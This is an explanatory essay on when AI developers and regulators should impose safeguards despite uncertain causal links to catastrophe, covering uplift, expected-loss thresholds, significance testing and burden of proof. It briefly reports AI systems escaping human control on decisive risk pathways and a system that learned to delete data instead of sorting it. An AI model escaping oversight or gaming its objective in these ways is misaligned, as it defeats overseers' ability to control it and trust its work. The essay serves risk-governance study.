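# Deciding when to act on uncertain causal links to catastrophic AI risk

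## Causal links, thresholds and two ways to treat uncertainty

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a system before anyone has shown that it would cause a catastrophe. Regulators of drugs and pollutants have faced the same difficulty for decades. They must decide what to do when the evidence suggests a danger but does not prove it, and choosing to wait for proof also has consequences.

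Suppose a developer has just trained a language model that is good at biology. The model may help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen, or it may only repeat what textbooks and search engines already offer. The developer can release it to everyone, release it with safeguards that block certain questions, or keep it in-house. If the model adds nothing to what an attacker could already do, the safeguards block useful answers for students and vaccine researchers without reducing the risk. If it does add something, an open release could contribute to mass deaths. Better evidence tends to arrive late. Large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, while the most capable models advance from week to week.

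### The chain from a model to a catastrophe

A chain of steps lies between the release and the catastrophe. Each step is a causal link, which is real only if changing the first thing would change the second. This is the idea behind counterfactual theories of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), these theories explain the claim that one event caused another through the conditional that the second would not have occurred without the first. The developer therefore compares a world with the release to a world without it.

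| Step | Difference the release would have to make |
|---|---|
| Access | A person who intends harm can use the model and get past its safeguards |
| Added capability | That person can do more with the model than with other tools |
| Attempt | More people try, or the same people try something more dangerous |
| Success | A larger share of the attempts works |
| Scale of harm | A successful attack does more damage |

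Uplift is the usual word for how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A model that explains a laboratory procedure perfectly gives no uplift to someone who already had an equally good explanation.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates part of such a chain for cyberattacks, using Anthropic's model Mythos Preview as its example. The calculation counts only the extra attempts that the model causes, as a fraction of the attempts that would happen anyway, and gives those extra attempts their own success rate. For attacks through a software supplier or an online service, the central estimate is 5% more attempts, 1% of which succeed, adding $0.18 billion in harm. The paper aims to find which release conditions would keep the harm from a model this capable below a statutory benchmark of $1 billion.

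Such a figure depends on the baseline, which is what an attacker could use without the model. That might be only a search engine, last year's models, or a rival's model that comes out next month. Two analysts who agree on every observation can still disagree about uplift because they assume different baselines. This is a good reason to recalculate the added harm under several baselines, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does.

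Substitutes also complicate the theory. The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory in 1973 and later revised it radically in response to doubts about pre-emption, according to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose an attacker uses model A but would otherwise have used model B with equal success. Withholding A would have saved nobody, so on the simple comparison A made no difference, even though the attacker used it. That may be the right answer for A's developer, who controls only A, but it is wrong for a regulator who can restrict both models. The comparison world therefore depends on who is deciding and what they can change.

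Definitions of harm differ in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a causal account, in which a decision harms a person if it is a cause of harm to her, from a counterfactual account, in which it harms her if she would have been better off without it. A developer deciding on a release needs the counterfactual account because it wants to know what the release would change.

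### Decisive and accumulative pathways

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, a public policy from 2023 on managing catastrophic risk as its models grew more capable, included a counterfactual test. It defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that this wording leaves out a lot. For example, an AI arms race could make a war more likely without any model directly causing it, and several models that are each below the catastrophic threshold could together exceed it.

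The objection rests on a broader distinction that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws between decisive and accumulative pathways. On a decisive pathway, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to human extinction or unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligent system that escapes human control. On an accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the resilience of institutions, markets and public trust, until a triggering event causes a collapse that a healthier society would have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce one another. It makes the pathway easier to understand but gives no estimate of its likelihood.

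Accumulative harm is harder to attribute because it can occur even without any one of its contributing causes. Suppose that any three of five AI-driven disruptions are enough to bring down a country's payment system, and all five occur. The system would still have failed without any one of them, so by the simple counterfactual comparison none of the five made a difference. In 1985 Richard Wright proposed a legal test for such cases, which defines a cause as a necessary element in a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recommends this definition to the Scottish courts. Each of the five disruptions passes the test, because each belongs to a group of three that is sufficient but would not be without it.

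A court can use this test to identify the contributors, but a regulator also needs to know how much good a restriction would do. To estimate that, it is more useful to compare what happens with and without changes to a whole group of systems at once. In the example, restricting one disruption achieves nothing, but restricting three prevents the collapse.

### Three doubts, and the difference between chance and ignorance

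A developer can be unsure whether a link exists at all, since the model may give novices no uplift. This is separate from doubt about how strong the link is if it exists. Osimani (2013), in *An Epistemic Analysis of the Precautionary Principle*, separates the two in her formula for decisions about drugs, which has one term for the probability that a side effect occurs and another for the probability that the drug causes it. A rare side effect can be more certainly due to the drug than a common one.

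Doubt about the strength of a causal link can include doubt about its direction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used language models to estimate how AI would change each factor in a set of attack scenarios. Occasionally the estimate for a factor was lower with AI than without it, on the reasoning that an AI tool would add friction to the attacker's work.

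The developer may also have drawn the chain wrongly, with a step missing or a route left out, and measuring the existing links carefully does not remove this doubt. The same work divided the total uplift among the risk factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory that gives each factor its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The division depended heavily on the scenario. A factor that was crucial in one risk model was often insignificant in another, or even reduced the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contains a related caveat. It treats extra attacks as a fraction of existing attacks, so its estimates of harm are too low if the number of extra attacks comes to depend on what AI can do instead of on how many attackers there are.

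Sources also differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps causal pathways from AI to several kinds of catastrophe, gives several million deaths as an example, while Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to thousands. A causal chain that reaches the lower threshold may well fall short of the higher one.

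All three doubts are gaps in knowledge, which are different from chance. Even if a developer knew every link exactly, whether a particular attacker's culture grew or died would still be a matter of luck. The economist Alan Randall makes this distinction in his account of precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that he uses "threat" for the chance of harm and "evidence" for how incomplete our knowledge of the world is.

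A figure like "30%" can describe either kind of uncertainty. It may mean that a known form of help lets three attempts in ten succeed, or that the developer is 30% sure that the model helps at all. Successes and failures even out over many attempts in the first case but not in the second, because there the model helps either every attacker of that kind or none of them. Further research can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, which gives the developer a reason to release in stages and learn along the way.

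### Errors, thresholds and the burden of proof

A decision made under such uncertainty can go wrong in two ways. Acting on a link that is not real is a false alarm, or type I error, and failing to act on a real link is a miss, or type II error. For example, antivirus software raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless program and makes a miss when it lets a malicious one through. Researchers usually guard more against false alarms, because a false finding misleads later work. The balance may be different in regulation, because wrongly believing a substance is safe can be disastrous.

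The threshold for action is the probability of harm, or of a causal link, above which a developer or regulator takes a protective measure. It should fall as the possible harm grows relative to the burden of the measure. A 10% chance that a model helps with mass murder may justify a filter on biology questions, but the same chance of bad cooking advice justifies very little.

Rules also differ in who has to prove what. Under an older style of regulation, an activity goes ahead until its opponents show that it is harmful. A rule-out standard reverses this burden by requiring safeguards unless the evidence shows that a dangerous capability is absent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversed burden requires the proponent to prove safety only up to some threshold, which someone still has to choose, and not with absolute certainty, as critics sometimes assume. Who bears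 the burden also affects how much anyone finds out about harm, since a company that may sell its product until others prove it harmful has a reason not to investigate.

A developer that carries the burden of proof can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People can be more or less confident in the conclusion, even if it is stated without qualification, and that confidence is difficult to measure.

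### Where precautionary principles place causal doubt

Precautionary principles are the best-known attempt to write rules for acting before there is proof. Turner and Hartzell (2004) report in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them. The harm condition describes the damage an activity might do. The knowledge condition specifies how much one must know about the causal link between the activity and the damage. The remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold. For the biology model, a rule might require the developer to block the relevant questions (remedy) if some scientific evidence indicates (knowledge) that the model could help someone cause mass deaths (harm).

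The knowledge condition of a precautionary rule sets how much evidence of a causal link the rule requires, and small changes to it produce very different rules. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives two examples. One bans an activity if it might possibly lead to irreversible harm. The other asks for some scientific evidence that the harm will follow, and then requires a substitute if one is feasible. The first would block the release of almost any capable model, because it is so easy to show that harm is possible. Turner and Hartzell add that a very strict knowledge condition also fails, because the rule then no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. It is disputed whether any knowledge condition avoids both problems, but a regulator who adopts such a rule has to choose one.

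### One trial, two reports

The choice is partly about how much evidence to demand and partly about how to present it to the decision-maker. An accept-or-reject test gives the decision-maker only a verdict, established or not established, while an uncertainty-carrying framework gives a probability or a range of probabilities. Osimani finds the same contrast in German drug law. Under the older system of "danger avoidance", the authorities counted only harms with a certain causal link to the drug. Under "risk prevention", they also count suspected harms, each weighted by the probability that the link is real.

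A hypothetical trial shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ. The developer gives the model to 20 people without laboratory training and sets them a harmless task that stands in for one stage of making a pathogen. Four of them succeed. Earlier studies have shown that 10% of such people succeed without the model, so about two successes would be expected if the model made no difference.

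An analyst who runs a conventional significance test finds that, if the model added nothing, four or more successes would still occur 13% of the time. This exceeds the customary 5% limit, so the analyst reports "not established".

A second analyst starts with what experts believed before the trial, which was a 15% probability that the model doubles the success rate to 20% and an 85% probability that it makes no difference. Four successes in 20 are about 2.4 times as probable if the rate has doubled as if it has not. The analyst applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which raises the 15% to 30%, and reports "30% likely".

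Neither has made a mistake. The 13% is the probability of seeing at least this many successes if the model adds nothing, not the probability that the model adds nothing. Osimani objects that such tests leave no room for a probability of the causal link itself, which a precautionary decision needs. The trial was also weak, which is not clear from the verdict. The analyst would have needed five successes to report "established", and a model that doubled the success rate would produce five or more only 37% of the time.

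If the law requires proof of harm, a finding of "not established" lets the developer release the model without safeguards. Under a rule-out standard, the developer must add safeguards after the same trial, because four successes are exactly the number expected from a doubling and so cannot show that the capability is absent. Given the 30% figure, a developer adds safeguards if its threshold for action is 10%, but not if it is 50%.

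Verdicts are also hard to combine. If five links must all hold and each is independently 80% likely to be real, the probability that all five are real is only 33%, but an assessor who accepts each link as "likely" will accept the whole chain. An assessor might also make the opposite error by dismissing ten independent pathways one at a time because each is only 10% likely to be real, although the chance that at least one is real is 65%.

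The probability's weakness is that, unlike the verdict, it depends on the starting belief. After the same trial, experts who began at 5% would end at 11%, and experts who began at 40% would end at 62%. A company that wants to release its model has a motive to prefer the first group. An honest report might give the whole range from 11% to 62%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. That range settles the decision for a developer with a threshold of 10%, but not for one with a threshold of 50%. Whether a range or a plain verdict leads to better release decisions depends on the consequences of errors, on the quality of the trials, safety cases and forecasts, and on how regulators and developers have fared when they acted before proof.

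## Expected loss, significance tests and the threshold for action

The developer of the biology model now has a report that the model is 30% likely to help novices, but needs a threshold for action to use this figure. The developer can use decision theory to derive the threshold from the stakes, by comparing the expected loss of each option. An option's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

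### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs five quantities:

- q, the probability that the causal link is real
- p, the probability of a catastrophe if the link is real and nobody acts
- L, the loss if the catastrophe happens
- e, the share of the risk that the protective measure removes
- C, the cost of the measure

If the developer does nothing, its expected loss is q·p·L. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still bears the part of the risk that the measure fails to remove, so its expected loss is C + (1 − e)·q·p·L. Acting is better when this second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

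**q > C / (e·p·L)**

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. In an invented example, safeguards cost $2 billion, mostly in useful answers that the model no longer gives. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion and has a 5% probability if the link is real. The safeguards remove 80% of that risk. The threshold is then 2 / (0.8 × 0.05 × 1,000), or 2/40, which is 5%.

| | Loss if the link is not real | Expected loss if the link is real | Expected loss at q = 0.3 |
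|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Release with safeguards | 2 | 12 | 5 |

At 30% the developer should clearly add the safeguards, even though it thinks the link is probably not real.

Doctors face the same problem when they choose between watching a patient and treating a disease that the patient may not have. The economist Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, sets out the threshold for this choice and traces early versions of the problem to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Here a false alarm adds 2 to the loss, and a miss adds 38 because the developer's expected loss is 50 instead of 12. The threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 38), which is again 5%. Manski adds that the decision-maker only needs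 to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. Safeguards would still be the right choice even if the developer's 30% estimate were more than five times too high.

The threshold is sensitive to the other quantities. Lowering p from 5% to 1% raises the threshold to 25%. If the safeguards cost more than 40, they are not worth buying even when the link is certain, because they reduce the expected loss by at most 40. If L is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and hardly any trial could bring the probability of the link down that far. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to act.

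Dollars are also a crude measure of loss. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, points out that a bet that is favourable for a man of moderate means at $1 may be a bad one at $1,000, at the same odds. If a society considers a loss of 1,000 more than 500 times as bad as a loss of 2, it should use a larger L, which lowers the threshold.

The same method works for more than two options. Suppose the developer can also keep the model in-house, which costs 10 and removes all of the risk. Releasing freely is then best below 5%, safeguards are best between 5% and 80%, and keeping the model in-house is best above 80%.

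### When the spread of belief matters

When a developer is making one decision about one link, only the average probability matters. Suppose the link is 10% likely on one theory of how novices learn and 50% likely on another, and the developer finds the two theories equally plausible. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 on the first theory and 25 on the second. The average is 15, the same as it was with a single estimate of 30%.

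This changes when several uncertain links have to be multiplied. Suppose a chain has two links, and the strength of each is the probability that its step succeeds. Each strength is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, so each averages 0.5. If the two strengths are independent, their product averages 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If they are always equal, the product is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, so it averages 0.41. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. If one strength is always 0.1 when the other is 0.9, the product averages only 0.09.

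The difference is much larger for longer chains. Five such links have an average joint strength of 3% if they are independent and 30% if they are fully correlated. With a threshold of 5%, the developer would release without safeguards in the first case and add them in the second, even though its beliefs about each link are the same. The earlier figure of 33% for five links that are each 80% likely was also calculated for independent links. If either all five are real or none is, the figure is 80%.

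The probabilities of such links are likely to be correlated. A model that reasons well may be better both at planning an experiment and at working out why it failed. The developer's errors can also be correlated, for example if it estimated two steps with the same flawed test. An assessor who gives one average for each link and multiplies them assumes, perhaps without noticing, that neither kind of correlation exists.

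### What it is worth to find out first

The spread of belief also determines how much the developer would gain from more research. Suppose it could learn for certain, before acting, whether the link is real. It would then add safeguards only if the link is real, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 12, or 3.6. Without that knowledge, the best option has an expected loss of 5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1.4, because it gives the developer a 70% chance of avoiding an unnecessary loss of 2. It would be worth nothing if the developer were already sure either way, and it is worth most, 1.9, when the probability is at the threshold.

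The figure of 1.4 holds only if waiting does no harm. Suppose that the risk and the cost of safeguards both build up evenly over the model's time on the market, and that the study takes a quarter of that time. If the developer releases the model without safeguards while it waits, its expected loss is 6.45, which is worse than adding safeguards permanently without doing the study. If it adds safeguards at the start and removes them when the study finds no link, its expected loss is 3.95. Waiting without safeguards is better than adding them permanently only if the study takes less than about 12% of the time. So a developer can accept that more research is needed and still have good reason to add safeguards first, as long as it can remove them later.

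### The Neyman-Pearson test on the same example

Studies give imperfect knowledge, and researchers usually interpret them with a method that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in 1928 and 1933. Their test starts with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and an alternative. The researcher first limits the rate of false alarms, by convention to 5%, and then looks for a test within that limit that has a low rate of misses. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect.

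Suppose the developer runs another trial and reduces the result to a single measurement. The measurement follows a normal distribution centred on 0 if the link is not real and on 2 if it is. The standard error is 1, so about two thirds of results fall within 1 of the centre. Under a one-sided 5% test, the link counts as "established" if the measurement is above 1.64. If the link is real, the measurement still falls below this cutoff 36% of the time.

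Suppose the developer adds safeguards only when the test establishes the link. If there is no link, it still adds them in 5% of cases and loses 2 each time, an average of 0.1. If there is a link, its expected loss is 12 plus 36% of the extra 38 it loses when the test misses the link, or about 25.7. Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives an expected loss of about 7.8. Adding the safeguards without looking at the data gives 5.0, so the developer would do better to ignore the trial than to analyse it in the usual way and act on the result.

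The data are useful, though, with a better cutoff. The developer should act whenever the measurement is above −0.05, because the probability of the link is then above 5%. This rule has an expected loss of about 4.6. It raises a false alarm 52% of the time when there is no link, but misses a real link only 2% of the time. Even a measurement of exactly 0, the average result for a harmless model, leaves a 5.5% probability of a link, so the developer adds the safeguards. This rule would be a terrible way to establish facts, and it makes sense here only because the loss from adding safeguards is so small compared with the loss from missing a real link.

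If the measurement is 1.6, just short of significance, the analyst reports "not established". But Bayes' rule raises the probability of the link from 30% to 59%, almost twelve times the threshold for action.

These results change when false alarms are costly. The table keeps everything else the same and raises the cost of the safeguards.

| Cost of safeguards | Threshold for q | Best choice without data | 5% test | Best cutoff | False-alarm rate at best cutoff |
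|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | Act: 5.0 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 52% |
| 10 | 25% | Act: 13.0 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | Do nothing: 15.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 8% |
| 30 | 75% | Do nothing: 15.0 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 2% |

The conventional test is almost as good as the best possible rule when the safeguards cost 20 or 30, and matches it exactly when they cost about 24, twelve times the original figure. A regulator considering a filter on some biology questions should therefore use a different significance level from one considering a ban on a whole class of models.

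A more precise study also helps, and it makes the choice of error rates matter less. Researchers conventionally plan for a power of at least 80%, but this trial has only 64%. Raising it to 80% lowers the expected loss of the 5% test to 5.95, which is still worse than ignoring the data. Halving the standard error, which usually takes about four times as many participants, would lower the test's expected loss to 3.78, compared with 3.76 for the best cutoff.

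### Rudner and Jeffrey on what scientists should report

If the right cutoff depends on how harmful mistakes would be, anyone who declares a link established has made a judgement about that harm. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that this is true of science in general. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic detonation, and whether they had considered the problem in this form at all.

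Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A single verdict of safe or unsafe would then be wrong for either the vet or the doctor, and applying the children's standard to both would be too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the vet and the doctor can each compare it with their own threshold.

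The same thing happens with the AI trial. Suppose one company can add safeguards for 2, while another, whose customers are mostly biologists, would lose 30. At a probability of 59%, the first should act and the second should not, so no single verdict could be right for both.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p, a scientist must accept another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and this also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept that hypothesis or any other. He conceded that his own view had "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, it would be hard to put into practice, and it does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability.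 He thought these problems might show that his account was wrong, but not that Rudner's was right.

The dispute continues. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She appeals to the form in which advisers have to communicate their results and to the difference between private and public decisions. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* takes the other side, arguing that Rudner's later supporters have refuted neither Jeffrey's objection nor one by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements.

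For decisions about AI, Jeffrey seems right about the final step. Once an evaluator has a probability, turning it into a verdict only removes information that different users need. But the probability also depends on earlier choices, some of which involve value judgments. The 59% came from assuming that a real link would move the average measurement to 2. If the evaluator had assumed an average of 4 instead, the same measurement of 1.6 would have lowered the probability from 30% to 8%. Both calculations are correct for the size of effect they assume, and choosing between them means deciding how much help to an attacker is worth worrying about. An evaluator who reports a probability should therefore also report what size of effect counted as a link.

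### Wald's statistical decision theory

In work that began in 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing, as a whole, the procedure that turns study results into actions. Manski (2019) explains the method in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. The decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and the available actions. A decision rule assigns an action to every result the study might produce. Before seeing any data, the decision-maker calculates each rule's average outcome in each state, taken over all those possible results. The decision-maker discards any rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and then needs a criterion to choose among the rest.

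Deciding how much weight to give each state is unavoidable. Manski's lecture *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* considers a trial of a new treatment against an old one with a known success rate. A rule is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. In this trial, the undominated rules are exactly those that adopt the new treatment when its successes exceed some cutoff, including significance tests and even rules that ignore the data. Similarly, in the AI example, the 5% test has a lower expected loss than always acting if there is no link (0.1 against 2), so rejecting the test in favor of always acting requires weighting the states.

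One way is to weight the states by their probabilities, as in the calculations above. Manski notes that, under fairly general conditions, this leads to the same choices as applying Bayes' rule after the data arrive and then minimising expected loss. That is why acting when the measurement is above −0.05 is the same rule as acting when the probability is above 5%. Some Bayesians consider it bizarre to average over results that never occurred. Manski answers that someone planning a study must consider results that have not occurred yet, and that people often have no credible starting probability for Bayes' rule.

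His own preference is to look at regret, the difference between the loss from a decision and the loss from the best decision for the true state. For a choice between two actions, the regret of a rule in a given state is the probability of an error multiplied by what the error costs. In the AI example, the regret of the 5% test is 0.1 if there is no link and 13.7 if there is one. A cutoff of about 0.05 makes both regrets equal, at just under 1, and no other cutoff has a smaller maximum. The developer can calculate this without the 30%, and the result is very close to the cutoff that used it. (Criteria of this kind are most useful when experts dispute the probability.)

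Manski objects that significance tests ignore the second factor in this product, the size of the loss. A planner should tolerate an error less when it does more harm, but the conventional error rates are the same however large the loss. Manski adds that the theory of testing gives no reason to limit the rate of false alarms to 5% while allowing a 10% to 20% rate of misses, and that standard tests cannot deal with more than two treatments. The developer has more than two as soon as keeping the model in-house becomes an option. He also cites a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association, which warned against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value, such as the 13% from the developer's first trial, passes a threshold.

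Manski (2019), *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, proposes using statistical decision theory instead of significance tests. In many medical settings, this means choosing the treatment that did better in the trial. With 145 patients on each of two treatments, choosing by a 5% test lowers the average success rate by 5 percentage points in the worst case, compared with always knowing the better treatment. Choosing the better performer lowers it by at most 1 point. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020), which considers only decisions based on a single trial, also finds that this simple rule performs much better than testing.

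That simple rule should not be copied for AI. It works because giving patients the worse of two treatments does the same harm whichever treatment it is. The nearest equivalent for the biology model is to side with whichever hypothesis fits the measurement better, which means a cutoff of 1. If safeguards carry a loss of 2, this rule's expected loss is 5.6. That is lower than the expected loss of the 5% test but higher than that of always acting, because the loss from a miss is 19 times the loss from a false alarm. Wald's method still works for AI, but each decision needs its own losses.

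### Are conventional error rates the real problem?

Defenders of testing can reply that this is an objection to the 5% significance level, not to testing itself. Manski points out that in a choice between two actions, every decision rule can be read as a test, because it assigns each possible result to one action or the other. The best rule in the AI example is a test with a 52% false-alarm rate.

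Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, develop this defence. They reject the claim that hypothesis testing has no basis in decision theory, because Wald treated it as a special case of his own theory. Neyman and Pearson also presented their tests as "rules to govern our behaviour" and not as a way of discovering whether each hypothesis is true. (R. A. Fisher, who had pioneered significance testing, thought this view unworthy of science, but his complaint need not trouble a regulator, who does have to act.)

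Armstrong and colleagues calculate that, on this interpretation, the conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power amount to treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. If the loss instead grows with the size of the effect, a 5% test minimises the maximum regret only if a loss from wrongly abandoning the status quo counts about 102 times as much as an equal loss from wrongly keeping it. With equal weights, the false-alarm rate should be 50%. In the AI example a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so both ratios give more weight to the less harmful error.

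Fixing a binding rule in advance would also be valuable in AI regulation, because it would stop a company from choosing its experts after seeing the results. Armstrong and colleagues describe a thought experiment by the statistician L. J. Savage, in which specialists with different starting beliefs agree on a rule before a study begins. They may accept the one that minimises the largest expected loss any of them faces, if that loss is small. Once the data are in, some of them will want to withdraw, so the agreement has to be binding.

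Instead of testing at the 5% level, the developer and the regulator could make a binding agreement to act whenever the measurement is above 0, or to use a starting probability of 30% and a threshold for action of 5%. For a single decision with two options and known losses, a well-chosen test and a reported probability always lead to the same action. The accept-or-reject test does worse when somebody reuses the verdict, for instance to decide about a cheaper safeguard, assess a longer causal chain or combine the trial with a later one. Results about dangerous capabilities are likely to be reused in all these ways, so the probability should be published even where a fixed rule settles the first decision.

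### Reversing the burden of proof

Tests usually give one action what Manski calls a "privileged status", making it the default when the evidence is unclear. In American drug approval, as he describes it, the default hypothesis is that the new drug is no better than the existing treatment or placebo, so the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to sell it. If the default hypothesis is that an AI model gives no uplift, the burden falls on whoever wants safeguards.

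Under a rule-out standard, the developer assumes the link is real by default. In the example, the developer may leave out the safeguards only if the measurement is so low that a real link would produce one that low at most 5% of the time. This lowers the cutoff from 1.64 to 0.36. The developer now misses a real link 5% of the time instead of 36%, but adds unnecessary safeguards to a harmless model 36% of the time instead of 5%. The expected loss is 4.7, close to the minimum of 4.6.

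Reversing the burden of proof also improves developers' incentives. When others must prove harm, a developer with a dangerous model benefits from weak studies, because the model goes without safeguards 36% of the time after the original trial but only 1% of the time after one with half the standard error. If the developer must instead exclude harm, a harmless model is cleared 64% of the time after the original trial and 99% of the time after the more precise one, so a developer that believes its model is safe has a reason to pay for good evidence.

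Reversing the burden is a good rule when safeguards are cheap but a poor one when they are very expensive, because it still fixes the false-alarm and miss rates without regard to cost. If the safeguards cost 20, presuming harm has an expected loss of 14.4, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary test. If they cost 30, the expected loss of presuming harm rises to 19.7, and the developer would do better to ignore the data and never act, which has an expected loss of 15.

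Someone must also choose the size of the effect to exclude, because no trial can exclude every effect, however small. If the developer must rule out an average measurement of 1 instead of 2, a completely harmless model passes only 26% of the time. A dangerous model passes one trial in 20 by luck, so a developer that runs five independent trials and submits only the most favourable has a 23% chance of getting it cleared. A regulator can prevent this selective reporting by requiring developers to register every trial before it starts.

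The presumption of harm does not depend on how plausible the link was to begin with. For a model with only a 1% probability of a real link, releasing without safeguards has an expected loss of 0.5. Presuming harm and running the trial raises the expected loss to 0.85, not counting the cost of the trial. With these figures, a regulator should reverse the burden of proof only for models it already has some reason to suspect.

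## Precautionary rules where the probability is disputed

A 5% threshold helps the developer of the biology model only if the developer can tell whether the probability of the causal link is above or below 5%. Experts who have read the same studies might put that probability at 1% or at 40%. For larger catastrophes, such as human extinction, some critics doubt that public decisions should use any probability estimate.

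### Can anyone justify a number?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, as an insurer does with drivers from the same city, calculate from a trusted model, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, or ask for trust based on a good forecasting record. Extinction caused by AI has no set of similar past events to count and no theory as reliable as the physics of asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and in one forecasting tournament the judgements differed by a factor of at least 100.

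Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record would not help much, because the usual scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who reports the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. But that figure assumes the two forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, luck affects both scores almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough, or about 1,000 if all the events have a true probability below 1%. Skill with rare events is therefore difficult but not impossible to measure. The missing reference class is a more serious problem, since someone good at forecasting floods may know nothing about superintelligent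 AI.

The objection is weaker for the biology model, because a trial can measure whether novices do better with it. It is strongest for the last links in the chain, which nobody can test. Even a reliable overall probability of extinction would be the wrong number for most decisions, because a regulator needs to know how much a particular measure would change that probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In practice, this means deciding by the lowest estimate. The biology safeguards would only be a burden if the link is not real, so a regulator following this advice would not require them, even if half the experts put the probability at 40%. Narayanan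 and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but this is a probability judgement too, and it is no easier to justify than the ones they reject.

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have long regulated risks they could not calculate precisely, such as climate change and pandemics. He also thinks the steps towards extinction have precedents even if the whole sequence does not. AI already beats people at chess and Go. Some systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but learned to delete it instead. Humans and invasive animals have driven other species extinct. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each step and multiplying these probabilities together. The precedents show that the steps are possible, but people can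 still disagree widely about how likely each one is. If three steps each have a probability between 10% and 90%, given the steps before them, the product is between 0.1% and 73%.

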